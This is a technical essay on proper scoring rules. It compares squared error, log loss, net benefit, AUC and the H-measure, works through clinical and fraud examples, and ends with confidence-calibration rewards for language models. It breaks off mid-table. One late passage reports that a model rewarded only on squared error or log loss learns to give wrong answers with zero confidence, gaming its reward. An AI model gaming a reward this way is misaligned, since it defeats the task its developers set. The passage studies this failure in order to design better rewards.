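The machine-learning model was better for hardy plants, which suffer only in severe cold, and worse for delicate ones that a light frost can kill. Farmers with hardy plants should therefore use a different model from farmers with delicate ones, although their decisions look almost the same. The wind farm had eleven possible actions, which together covered the whole range of output, and its results were closest to the CRPS ranking. The theory predicts this, because a decision that depends on every part of the range weights errors much as CRPS does.

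The size of these differences is less certain than their pattern. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for such decisions, so they invented plausible ones, and they studied only one year. They also scored each model against its own record of past weather, which could account for part of the difference between the two models.

### Training forecasts for profit

Raeth and Ludwig suggest training weather models on the cost function itself, and several other researchers are working on this kind of training. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) argues that investors should judge forecasts by the trades they lead to, accounting for transaction costs and trading limits. An accurate forecast of a 0.1% rise can't be traded at a profit if buying and selling costs 0.2%. Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke find that squared error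 often correlates weakly or even negatively with the risk-adjusted returns of portfolios built on the forecasts. They derive a risk-adjusted error measure for multiple assets, which reduces to squared error under quite restrictive assumptions.

Forecasts trained on a battery's profit are harder to reuse. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* shows that the overall level of a price forecast matters little to a battery, so training on profit does little to make the level accurate. This does no harm if the battery uses the forecasts unchanged. But if a later step corrects them, for instance by capping prices that look too high, the wrong level can distort the daily curve and lead to worse trades.

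## What if some cost ratios are more likely than others?

Squared error counts every cost ratio equally, but the people who use a particular model usually have cost ratios in a narrow range. A surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes that may contain cancer might operate when the risk is only 5% or 10%, because the operation does little harm and a missed cancer comes back. Squared error gives only 15% of its weight to cost ratios between 0.05 and 0.2. Half of its weight goes to ratios above 0.5, where an unnecessary operation would be worse than a missed cancer. It can therefore favour a model that is worse for everyone who might use it.

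*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) repeats an example of this. A patient has a true risk of 10%. One model forecasts 0% and another 25%, with expected squared errors of 0.100 and 0.1125. But a patient who would want treatment at a risk of 5% or more gets the wrong advice from the forecast of 0% and the right advice from the forecast of 25%. The forecast of 25% gives the wrong advice only to patients with c between 0.1 and 0.25. The forecast of 0% has the lower expected squared error because it gives the wrong advice over a narrower range of c, from 0 to 0.1.

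### Two tests for cancer that has spread

The best-known version of this objection comes from Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagined surgical patients, 20% of whom have cancer in nearby lymph nodes, and two tests for it. The sensitive test detects 95% of the cancers but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. The specific test detects only 50% of the cancers but gives a false alarm for just 5% of the healthy patients.

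Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease. The sensitive test misses 10 of them and raises 400 false alarms. The specific test misses 100 and raises 40 false alarms. If a yes or no counts as a forecast of 1 or 0, the mean squared error is the share of mistakes, which is 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. But at c = 0.05, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the total misclassification cost is 400 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95 = 29.5 for the sensitive test and 40 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.95 = 97 for the specific one.

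Assel and colleagues grade tests by their net benefit, which is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × c/(1 − c)) / number of patients.

The factor c/(1 − c) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, so it is 1/19 at c = 0.05. At that threshold the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169, equivalent to finding 169 cancers per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The comparison also includes treating everyone, treating no one, and four versions of a logistic model. One version is calibrated, and the other three shift the log-odds of every forecast, so that a true risk of 20% is forecast as 40%, 8% or 3%.

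| Test or model | Squared error | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
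| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

Squared error ranks the specific test far above the sensitive one, and a model that underestimates risk above one that overestimates it. Net benefit reverses both rankings at the 5% and 10% thresholds. Treating everyone has the worst squared error, but it easily beats the specific test on net benefit at the 5% threshold.

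Part of the gap comes from how one turns a yes or no into a probability. A surgeon can operate on everyone without believing that everyone has cancer. At any threshold up to 20%, forecasting a 20% risk for every patient leads to the same operations as forecasting 100%, but the squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.80. Assel and colleagues also scored the two tests using the observed frequency of cancer after each result in place of 0 and 1. The risk is 32% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one for the sensitive test, and 71% and 12% for the specific test. The squared errors become 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific one, so the specific test still ranks ahead.

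Squared error favors the specific test because it gives every value of c equal weight. After this correction, the sensitive test has the lower expected loss for users with c between 0.024 and 0.2, and the specific test does for users with c between 0.2 and 0.71. Integrated over c, the sensitive test's advantage is 0.0033 and the specific test's is 0.0141. Squared error therefore picks the right test for a user whose c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which is not true of any surgeon.

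Assel and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected squared error to fail, so their results show that it can mislead but not how often it does. They do cite a published comparison of tests for Zika infection in which a rule that found 81% of infections had a much worse squared error than a rule that found 29%. Other common scores can fail in the same way. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, report that F1 also favours the more specific test in a similar cancer example.

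### Decision curves

Net benefit is the cost-weighted error on a different scale. With a base rate of π,

net benefit at c = π − (cost-weighted error at c)/(1 − c).

For the sensitive test at 5%, this is 0.2 − 0.0295/0.95 = 0.169. The two measures therefore rank models in the same order at any one threshold.

Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve in 2006. It plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside a line for treating no one, which stays at zero, and a line for treating everyone, which starts at the base rate and reaches zero where the threshold equals the base rate. A test is worth using only where its curve is above both lines. In the example, the sensitive test is worth using at thresholds from 2.4% to 32%, and the specific test from 12% to 71%. A surgeon whose threshold is 5% does better to operate on everyone than to rely on the specific test.

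Net benefit at a single threshold c is proper but not strictly proper, so a distorted model can score as well as a calibrated one. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, took a calibrated model, raised every forecast of 30% or more and lowered every forecast below 30%. No forecast crossed 30%, so the net benefit at that threshold stayed at 0.384. The distorted model would be less useful to anyone with a different threshold.

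Zhu and colleagues add that net benefit at one threshold applies that threshold to every patient, although a younger patient may want an operation at a lower risk than an older one.

### AUC and the H-measure

Medical researchers often report AUC. Hand (2009) showed in *Measuring classifier performance* that using AUC implies a choice of cost ratio even though AUC measures only ranking, and that this choice changes from one model to the next.

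Suppose that each user picks the cheapest threshold for their own c. For a calibrated model, AUC is then

AUC = 1 − (average cost-weighted error) / [2π(1 − π)],

where the average uses the model's own forecasts as the list of cost ratios. A model that gives most patients a forecast near 2% is judged mostly by users with c near 0.02, and a model that gives most patients 40% by users with c near 0.4.

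The two cancer tests both have an AUC of 0.725. With observed frequencies as forecasts, AUC averages the sensitive test's cost over c = 0.024 (41% of the weight) and c = 0.32 (59%), and the specific test's cost over c = 0.12 (86%) and c = 0.71 (14%). Both averages are 0.088, so the tests tie, but the averages are over users with different cost ratios. Hand objects that how bad it is to miss a cancer depends on the disease and not on the test, and compares the practice to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

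Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights on c for every model. It averages the lowest cost that a user with each c could reach, then compares this with the average for a score that carries no information:

H = 1 − (weighted average cost) / (weighted average cost with an uninformative score).

A perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Hand recommends that researchers choose weights to suit their problem, but also report a standard version with the density 6c(1 − c), known as Beta(2, 2), so that others can compare results.

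The standard version makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't resolve Assel and colleagues' objection. Its weights peak at c = 0.5, and the range from 0.05 to 0.2 gets 10% of the total, less than under squared error. H is 0.10 for the sensitive cancer test and 0.29 for the specific one. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) proposed a new standard for problems where one class is rare, with weights that peak where c equals the base rate. But the curve is broad, so with a base rate of 2%, about a quarter of the weight still falls on c above 0.5.

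The H-measure also assumes that users find the threshold that minimizes their expected loss, so it ignores calibration. All four versions of the logistic model in the table have the same H because they rank patients identically, but their net benefit at 5% ranges from 0.092 to 0.160. Zhu and colleagues show that when the forecasts are calibrated, H equals a rescaled proper score with the same weights.

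Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's problem comes from assuming that users choose the thresholds that minimize their costs. If users instead flag a random share of cases, whatever their costs, their average cost depends on the model only through its AUC, as described earlier, and the distribution of c (here uniform) is the same for every model. Ignoring their costs greatly raises these users' average cost. With equal classes and misclassification costs of 2c and 2(1 − c), even a perfect ranking leaves an average cost of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

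AUC is therefore a consistent measure for people who set thresholds without regard to costs, or who flag a varying share of cases. Flores and colleagues recommend it only when there is a quota of cases to flag that nobody knows in advance. With a known quota of K cases, of which T are true positives, and P positives in total, the cost is c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T. Only T depends on the model, so the cost ratio doesn't affect which model is better. Neither situation applies to the surgeon, who can operate on as many patients as need it and has a fairly good idea of c.

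### Weights that follow the users

The mixture theorem allows any weights on c, so one reply to Assel and colleagues is to keep proper scoring rules and change the weights. Zhu and colleagues do this for medical models, using Beta densities as the weights. If most patients regard a miss as about seven times as bad as a false alarm, the density should peak at c = 1/8. Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) both peak there, but Beta(3, 15) is narrower, so it suits a group of patients with more similar views.

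The loss is easy to compute with standard statistical software. If F(q; α, β) is the share of a Beta(α, β) distribution that lies below q, and m = α/(α + β) is its mean, then

S(q, 0) = m·F(q; α + 1, β),

S(q, 1) = (1 − m)·[1 − F(q; α, β + 1)].

With a Beta(2, 8) distribution over cost ratios, a forecast of 20% has a loss of 0.064 if the patient is healthy and 0.301 if the patient is ill. Under half the squared error, the losses would be 0.02 and 0.32.

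Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on a million simulated patients, half of them ill. Two perfectly calibrated models had the same AUC, 0.831, and the same squared error, 0.156. With weights from Beta(2, 5), which favours low thresholds, the second model did better, scoring 0.073 against 0.096 (lower is better). It also had the higher net benefit at a threshold of 30%, 0.384 against 0.327.

To choose the density, Zhu and colleagues suggest showing doctors realistic patients with their estimated risks and asking which ones they would treat, since the answers reveal the doctors' thresholds. They also argue that the density's exact shape matters little, because Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) gave the same ranking of the models on their partly simulated prostate cancer data.

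That doesn't hold for the two cancer tests. Every user acts the same way on a yes or no result, so a test's average cost depends only on the mean of c. Under Beta(2, 8) the mean is 0.2, and the two tests tie at an average cost of 0.088. Under Beta(3, 15) the mean is 0.167, and the sensitive test is better, at 0.075 against 0.090. Both densities peak at the same c, and a doctor might be confident about that peak but have no idea how wide the curve should be.

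### Averaging over a plausible interval

Flores and colleagues make this complaint about Beta weights and ask doctors only for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds. Every c between those limits counts equally. The resulting score takes one extra step to compute.

Suppose c is uniformly distributed between a and b. Let q* be the forecast clipped to that range, so that a forecast below a becomes a and one above b becomes b. Clipping doesn't change anyone's decision. For example, if a is 0.05 and b is 0.2, every user acts the same way on a forecast of 60% as on one of 20%.

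If y = 0, users with c between a and q* act needlessly, and the average cost is

(1/(b − a)) ∫_a^{q*} c dc = (q*² − a²) / [2(b − a)].

If y = 1, users with c between q* and b fail to act, and the average cost is

(1/(b − a)) ∫_{q*}^b (1 − c) dc = [(1 − q*)² − (1 − b)²] / [2(b − a)].

Write y* for the clipped outcome, which is a when y = 0 and b when y = 1. Both results then fit one formula:

average cost = [(y − q*)² − (y − y*)²] / [2(b − a)].

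With a = 0 and b = 1, this is half the squared error. For a healthy patient with a forecast of 10% and an interval from 0.05 to 0.2, it is (0.01 − 0.0025)/0.3 = 0.025. We can check this directly: one-third of the users act, their average c is 0.075, and a third of 0.075 is also 0.025.

If the plausible costs differ by large factors, it may make more sense to spread the log-odds of c evenly over the interval, as log loss does over the whole range. The weights are then proportional to 1/[c(1 − c)]. Let D be the distance between a and b in log-odds, log[b/(1 − b)] − log[a/(1 − a)]. The same two integrals give

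average cost = log[(1 − a)/(1 − q*)] / D if y = 0,

average cost = log(b/q*) / D if y = 1.

This is the log loss of the clipped forecast minus the log loss of the clipped outcome, divided by D. (As Flores and colleagues print the formulas, the one for squared error lacks the factor of ½, as in their version for the full range, and the one for log loss lacks a minus sign. Without the minus sign, the better model gets the higher value in a formula that is meant to give a cost.)

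The next table applies each set of weights to the raw yes-or-no results of the two cancer tests, whose base rate is 20%.

| Weights on c | Share between 0.05 and 0.2 | Share above 0.5 | Cost, sensitive test | Cost, specific test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (squared error) | 15% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.070 |
| Beta(2, 2), the first H-measure standard | 10% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.070 |
| Beta(1.2, 1.8), the 2012 standard at this base rate | 21% | 34% | 0.166 | 0.076 |
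| Beta(2, 8) | 49% | 2% | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Beta(3, 15) | 64% | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| Uniform from 0.05 to 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0.059 | 0.093 |

The sensitive test scores better once most of the weight is on thresholds a surgeon might use. Assel and colleagues' example is therefore an argument against uniform weights, not against proper scoring rules in general.

Doctors could also average the decision curve evenly over the interval. This average of net benefit is also a proper score, with weights proportional to 1/(1 − c), because net benefit divides the cost by 1 − c. Between 0.05 and 0.2 those weights rise only from 1.05 to 1.25, so the average will nearly always agree with the clipped squared error there. Net benefit holds the harm of a miss constant and varies the harm of a false alarm, while the clipped squared error holds the sum of the two constant.

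The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences between forecasts on the same side of the interval. With an interval from 0.05 to 0.2, forecasts of 25% and 95% get the same score. This suits the surgeon, but if a hospital later used the same model for a riskier operation with a threshold of 60%, the score would not show how well the model works there.

### Breast cancer and tamoxifen

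Flores and colleagues applied the clipped scores to a case where doctors disagree about the threshold. The drug tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects, so guidelines recommend it only above a certain risk. The threshold is 1.66% under an older standard and 3% according to a US expert panel, and 2% is also common in the literature.

They compared four models on data from a large US screening consortium. Two are logistic regressions, with and without a measure of breast density, and two use XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They tailored one of the XGBoost models by setting its internal threshold to 2% during training.

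| Model | AUC | Squared error | Log loss | Squared error, 1.66% to 3% | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The tuned model has by far the worst squared error and log loss over the full range of thresholds, but the best scores for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A developer choosing by overall squared error would have rejected it first. The ranking holds under moderate changes to the two bounds but reverses as the interval widens towards the full range, because the tuned model does badly at higher thresholds.

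The interval scores look small because they are not divided by the interval's width. Dividing the squared errors by twice the width, 2 × 0.0134, gives an average cost per woman of about 0.025 for the first three models and 0.020 for the tuned one, on the scale where the two misclassification costs add up to 1. Dividing the log losses by D = 0.605 gives nearly the same figures. The tuned model's average cost is about a fifth lower than that of the other three.

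These scores come from one dataset, and Flores and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. They also did not compare against recalibrated versions of the ordinary models. In Pfohl and colleagues' study of statins, adjusting the thresholds with a calibration curve removed a similar advantage, and it might have removed some of the advantage here.

### What researchers report

Hardly anyone deliberately chooses how to weight the cost ratios. In Flores and colleagues' survey of 2024 papers from three conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT. At the third, CHIL, which covers machine learning in health care, 78.8% of the papers with binary classifiers reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Accuracy puts all its weight at c = 0.5, while AUC's weights depend on the model being evaluated.

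A stronger language model rechecked the papers on binary classifiers, and people checked only a handful, so the percentages are approximate. The stronger model also judged that most of the papers dealt with case-by-case decisions, with no quota. Flores and colleagues left that finding out of their summary because it required more complicated reasoning. If the finding is right, most of the papers that report AUC use a measure designed for a different kind of decision.

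### Plots that show every threshold

Researchers can put off choosing weights by plotting the cost-weighted error at every c, with each user's decision threshold set to their own c. This plot is called a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, or a Brier curve. The area under the curve is half the squared error, or the log loss if the horizontal axis shows the log-odds of c. A decision curve contains the same information on another scale.

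Cost curves, from Chris Drummond and Robert Holte, assume instead that each user picks the cheapest threshold. Their horizontal axis combines the cost ratio with the base rate:

z = c(1 − π) / [c(1 − π) + (1 − c)π].

On this axis, a fixed cutoff gives a straight line from its miss rate at z = 0 to its false alarm rate at z = 1. The sensitive cancer test's line rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the specific test's line falls from 0.5 to 0.05. They cross at z = 0.5, which corresponds to c = 0.2 when the base rate is 20%. Each of a model's cutoffs gives one such line, and the model's cost curve follows the lowest line at each z. Choosing the best cutoff at each z corrects for miscalibration, so the gap between a model's Murphy diagram and its cost curve, drawn on the same axes, is the loss due to miscalibration at each c.

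If one model's Murphy curve is below another's at every c, that model has the lower loss under every proper scoring rule, because the loss under each rule is a weighted sum of the curve's heights. There is then no need to choose weights. In Assel and colleagues' example, the calibrated logistic model is at least as good as its three distorted versions at every c, so no choice of weights would favor a distorted version.

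One model is seldom better than its rivals at every cost ratio. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten standard datasets, in which a single classifier was best throughout on only one dataset. Developers usually compare models they have improved in small steps, and the curves of such similar models tend to cross.

When the curves cross once, we only need to ask users which side of the crossing c is on. For the two cancer tests, whose curves cross at c = 0.2, the question is whether a missed cancer is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. A surgeon can answer that without describing a distribution over c. If the curves cross several times within the plausible interval, we still need an average. The curves are also noisy where few cases have forecasts near c, because two models differ in cost at c only on cases whose forecasts fall on opposite sides of it.

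### When the base rate varies and the costs don't

Sometimes the costs are fairly clear, but the model will serve hospitals with different rates of the disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes fixing c in this case and averaging over base rates instead. Like Elkan's correction for a new base rate, this approach assumes that only the proportions of sick and healthy patients change between hospitals.

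Each forecast then has a critical base rate, above which the doctor should act. Let r be the forecast after converting it to a population in which half the patients are ill. Multiplying its odds by the odds of the real base rate gives the odds for the patient, and the doctor acts if these are at least c/(1 − c). The critical base rate b* therefore satisfies

b*/(1 − b*) = [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − r)/r].

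For c = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the odds b*/(1 − b*) are (1/9) × (1/4) = 1/36, so b* is 2.7%. A doctor should treat this patient in a hospital where 5% of such patients have the disease, but not in one where 1% do.

If the base rate lies between a and d, the proposal spreads its log-odds evenly over that range, since the same disease can be ten times as common in one clinic as in another. In a hospital with base rate b, healthy patients make up a share 1 − b of the total and sick patients a share b. With b* clipped to the range, averaging over base rates gives an average cost proportional to

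c·log(d/b*) for healthy patients,

(1 − c)·log[(1 − a)/(1 − b*)] for sick patients,

where each expression is an average over the patients of that kind. This is again a clipped log loss, applied to the forecast 1 − b*, which is what the model would forecast in a population with a base rate of 1 − c. The paper states the result as an average net benefit. Averaging over both c and the base rate is possible too, but the formulas become much more complicated.

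The paper applies averaging over base rates to forecasts of death in intensive care, with equal misclassification costs. The forecasts had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but led to less accurate decisions for African American patients at every base rate. They separated high-risk from low-risk patients better among African American patients than among white patients, but they were badly miscalibrated for African American patients, and AUC ignores calibration. Only about a tenth of the sample was African American and about 10% of all patients died, so there is too little data to show that the pattern holds more widely.

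## Should a classifier be trained on squared error or log loss?

With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, both losses lead to the same probabilities, so the choice doesn't matter. With limited data or a model of the wrong form, log loss is usually the better default. It gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1, trains more easily with the usual sigmoid or softmax output, and makes the best use of the data when the model has the right form. Squared error is safer when most of the training examples the model confidently gets wrong are mislabeled, or when the model can influence the outcome it forecasts, as a language model does when it rates its own answers.

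### A rare event

Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent. The table shows how much each of three forecasts raises the expected loss above its minimum, which is 0.0099 for squared error and 0.0560 for log loss.

| Forecast | Added squared error | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.019 | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |

If the true probability is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected squared error by 0.8% and the expected log loss by 25%. A forecast of 1.9% is equally far from the truth and has the same expected squared error, but the forecast of 0.1% adds about five times as much expected log loss.

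The two losses differ in which cost ratios they emphasise. If a payment has a 1% risk of fraud, a forecast of 0.1% leads to the wrong decision for users with c between 0.001 and 0.01, where log loss has very large weights. If a false alarm costs the bank $20, this range corresponds to payments between about $2,000 and $20,000. For example, the forecast would lead the bank to approve a $3,980 payment, which costs $39.80 on average, when blocking it would cost $19.80. A bank that handles such payments has good reason to prefer log loss. If all its payments are below $1,000, its thresholds are above 1.9%, and none of the three forecasts changes a decision.

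Log loss also varies more from case to case, so the 25% overstates how much easier the error is to detect with log loss. A test set needs about 2,000 payments with squared error, and about 1,100 with log loss, for the gap between the forecasts of 0.1% and 1% to reach two standard errors.

Log loss has no upper limit. A fraud with a forecast of 1% has a log loss of 4.6 and a squared error of 0.98. With a forecast of one in a million, the log loss rises to 13.8, but the squared error rises only to 1.00.

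### Gradients and the logistic link

Most classifiers first compute a score z, which can be any number, and then convert it into a probability:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = log[q/(1 − q)].

This conversion is the logistic link. Training changes the score in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to z. Since dq/dz = q(1 − q), the gradients are

log loss: q − y,

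squared error: 2(q − y)·q(1 − q).

For a fraud (y = 1) with a forecast of 0.001, the gradient has a size of about 1 under log loss and about 0.002 under squared error. The log loss gradient is largest when the forecast is most wrong, whereas the squared error gradient is largest at a forecast of one third and almost disappears when the model is confidently wrong. A network trained on squared error can therefore take a long time to improve if it starts out with bad forecasts.

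Squared error with a logistic link is also not convex, meaning that its curve against z doesn't bend upwards everywhere. For a fraud, the loss falls from 1 to 0 as z rises. Because it stays between those limits, its curve has to bend downwards somewhere, and it does so wherever the forecast is below one third. Log loss is convex in z because its second derivative, q(1 − q), is always positive. In logistic regression, where z is a weighted sum of the features, a training algorithm therefore cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

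A different link can make squared error convex. For a proper rule with weight function w, the gradient is (q − y)·w(q)·dq/dz. If we choose the link so that dz/dq = w(q), the last two factors cancel, leaving a gradient of q − y and a positive second derivative, 1/w(q). This is the canonical link, which for log loss is the logistic link. For squared error, w = 2, so z = 2q, which amounts to ordinary linear regression on outcomes of 0 and 1.

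Squared error's matching link makes the problem convex but, as Buja and colleagues point out, often produces forecasts outside the range from 0 to 1. Moving these forecasts to the nearer of 0 and 1 can only lower the squared error, but the model still assumes that risk changes linearly with the inputs, which is seldom right for rare events. In a deep network, neither loss is convex in the weights, but the size of the gradient still affects training.

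### Why log loss is efficient when the model is right

Minimising log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes. If the model has the right form, no standard method gives more precise estimates in large samples. Intuitively, this is because the best way to combine measurements of unequal reliability is to weight each by one over its variance. An outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), and the weight function of log loss is 1/[q(1 − q)]. Squared error gives equal weight to cases with risks of 1% and 50%, although outcomes at 50% have about 25 times the variance.

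Suppose the odds of fraud in the bank's three groups of payments, sorted by failed PIN attempts, were instead 1 to 100, 1 to 10 and 1 to 1. Logistic regression on the number of attempts would then have the right form. Fitting it with squared error instead of log loss would raise the variance of the estimated log-odds for the safest group by 36%, so the bank would need 36% more payments to get the same precision.

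This advantage depends on the model having the right form. When the form is wrong, as in the staircase example, the loss whose weights match the users' cost ratios is better.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 1% of the training labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Payments with a true fraud risk of p are labeled "fraud" with frequency 0.01 + 0.98p, and a flexible model learns this frequency under either loss. A bank that knows the rate of wrong labels can correct the forecasts, or move its threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.108.

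The choice of loss matters when the model cannot fit every group separately. If a legitimate payment with a 0.1% fraud forecast is wrongly labeled "fraud", the label moves the score about 500 times as strongly under log loss as under squared error. A real fraud with the same forecast has exactly the same gradients, so squared error reduces the influence of wrong labels only by also reducing the influence of correct but surprising ones.

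### Experiments with neural networks

Log loss, which machine-learning papers often call cross-entropy, has long been the standard for neural network classifiers. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with squared error on 28 language, speech and vision tasks, training networks from five random starting points for each. Squared error was at least as accurate on 22 of the tasks, including 12 of the 14 language tasks and 7 of the 8 speech tasks. Its results also varied less between starting points on 21 of the 28.

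Most of the differences were below one percentage point. One of the largest was on a small dataset of news sentences, where the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. One network reached 73.2% with squared error and 69.4% with log loss. In vision, log loss had a clear advantage with only one network, EfficientNet, which classified 77.0% of the ImageNet photographs correctly with log loss and 74.6% with squared error.

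Hui and Belkin kept most of the settings that other researchers had tuned for log loss, which should have favoured log loss. But for squared error they raised the learning rate and removed the softmax, the multiclass version of the logistic link, because it seemed to hinder training. This fits the tiny gradients described above.

For most of the tasks with many classes, they also changed the target for the correct class from 1 to 15 or 30. With 1,000 classes, they used a target of 30 and gave the correct class's squared error 15 times the usual weight. The output that minimizes expected loss for a class with probability p is then 450p/(1 + 14p), so the outputs rank the classes correctly but have to be converted to get probabilities.

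The study measured accuracy and similar scores but not calibration. It is good evidence that models trained on squared error pick the right class about as often as models trained on log loss, but it doesn't show whether their probabilities are equally useful at other thresholds.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a small comparison of the probabilities that classifiers produce when trained with each loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability that another model's answer to a question was correct, once with log loss and once with squared error. They trained one such pair of classifiers on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and another pair on mathematics problems.

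| Training and test questions | Calibration error, log loss | Calibration error, squared error | Test squared error, log loss | Test squared error, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA, tested on other subjects | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics, tested on other subjects | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

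Classifiers trained on log loss and on squared error did about equally well on questions like those in training, even when scored by squared error. On other subjects, log loss was better in one case and squared error in the other. Only one classifier was trained per condition, so these differences could be chance.

Developers can also train on a weighted average of the two losses. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) did this in *this-that-model-1.0* for a small commercial model that chooses between options. They included squared error because it limits the penalty for rare confident errors. However, the average is still unbounded if log loss has any weight in it.

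### Why a yes-or-no reward makes stated confidence uninformative

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn higher rewards more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model also outputs a confidence level, the reward is the same whether that level is 10% or 100%, so the reward does not train the model to make it accurate.

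Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA and then prompted it to output its confidence in each answer. Nearly all the values were between 90% and 100%, although only 63% of its answers were right. Its AUC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error and squared error were both 0.37, the same as if it had always output 100%.

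Some models choose an option at random according to their own probabilities instead of stating a number. *Narrow Decision Models* explains why the same reward makes them overconfident. Suppose option A is correct 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model chooses A with probability q. Its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2q, the linear score from the first section, which is highest at q = 1.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also describes a simple remedy, which is to subtract the model's probability for the chosen option from the reward. If c_a is 1 when option a is correct and 0 otherwise, and q_a is the model's probability for a, the average update is the sum over the options of (c_a − q_a) times the gradient of q_a. This is half the gradient descent update for the squared error summed over the options. In the example, it is zero at q = 0.6, the true probability.

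### Squared error as a reward

For models that write out an answer and a confidence q, Damani and colleagues used the reward

1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The combined reward is the yes-or-no reward minus the squared error. The training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some of the paragraphs needed to answer them removed so that the model would often have to be unsure.

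| Test | Reward | Accuracy | AUC of confidence | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes or no | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | Yes or no | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | With squared error | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved the stated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The gain over a constant forecast was modest, since always stating 62% on HotpotQA would give a squared error of 0.235. On other datasets the confidence was still off by 0.21 on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but takes confidence from both the model's reasoning and its final answer.

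Mixing in the yes-or-no reward is essential because a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then forecasts. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and have no squared error. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on squared error alone and on log loss alone. Its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four of their datasets.

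How large the reward for a correct answer must be depends on the scoring rule. Let λ be this reward and p the chance that an answer is correct. The expected reward with honest confidence is

W(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0).

The model benefits from giving its best answer if W never falls as p rises. Because S is proper, the terms with derivatives of S cancel, and the slope of W is λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. For squared error, the term in brackets is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough and gives W(p) = p². For log loss, it is log[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

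Tan and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. All the rewards in the table include 1 for a correct answer.

| Penalty on confidence | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
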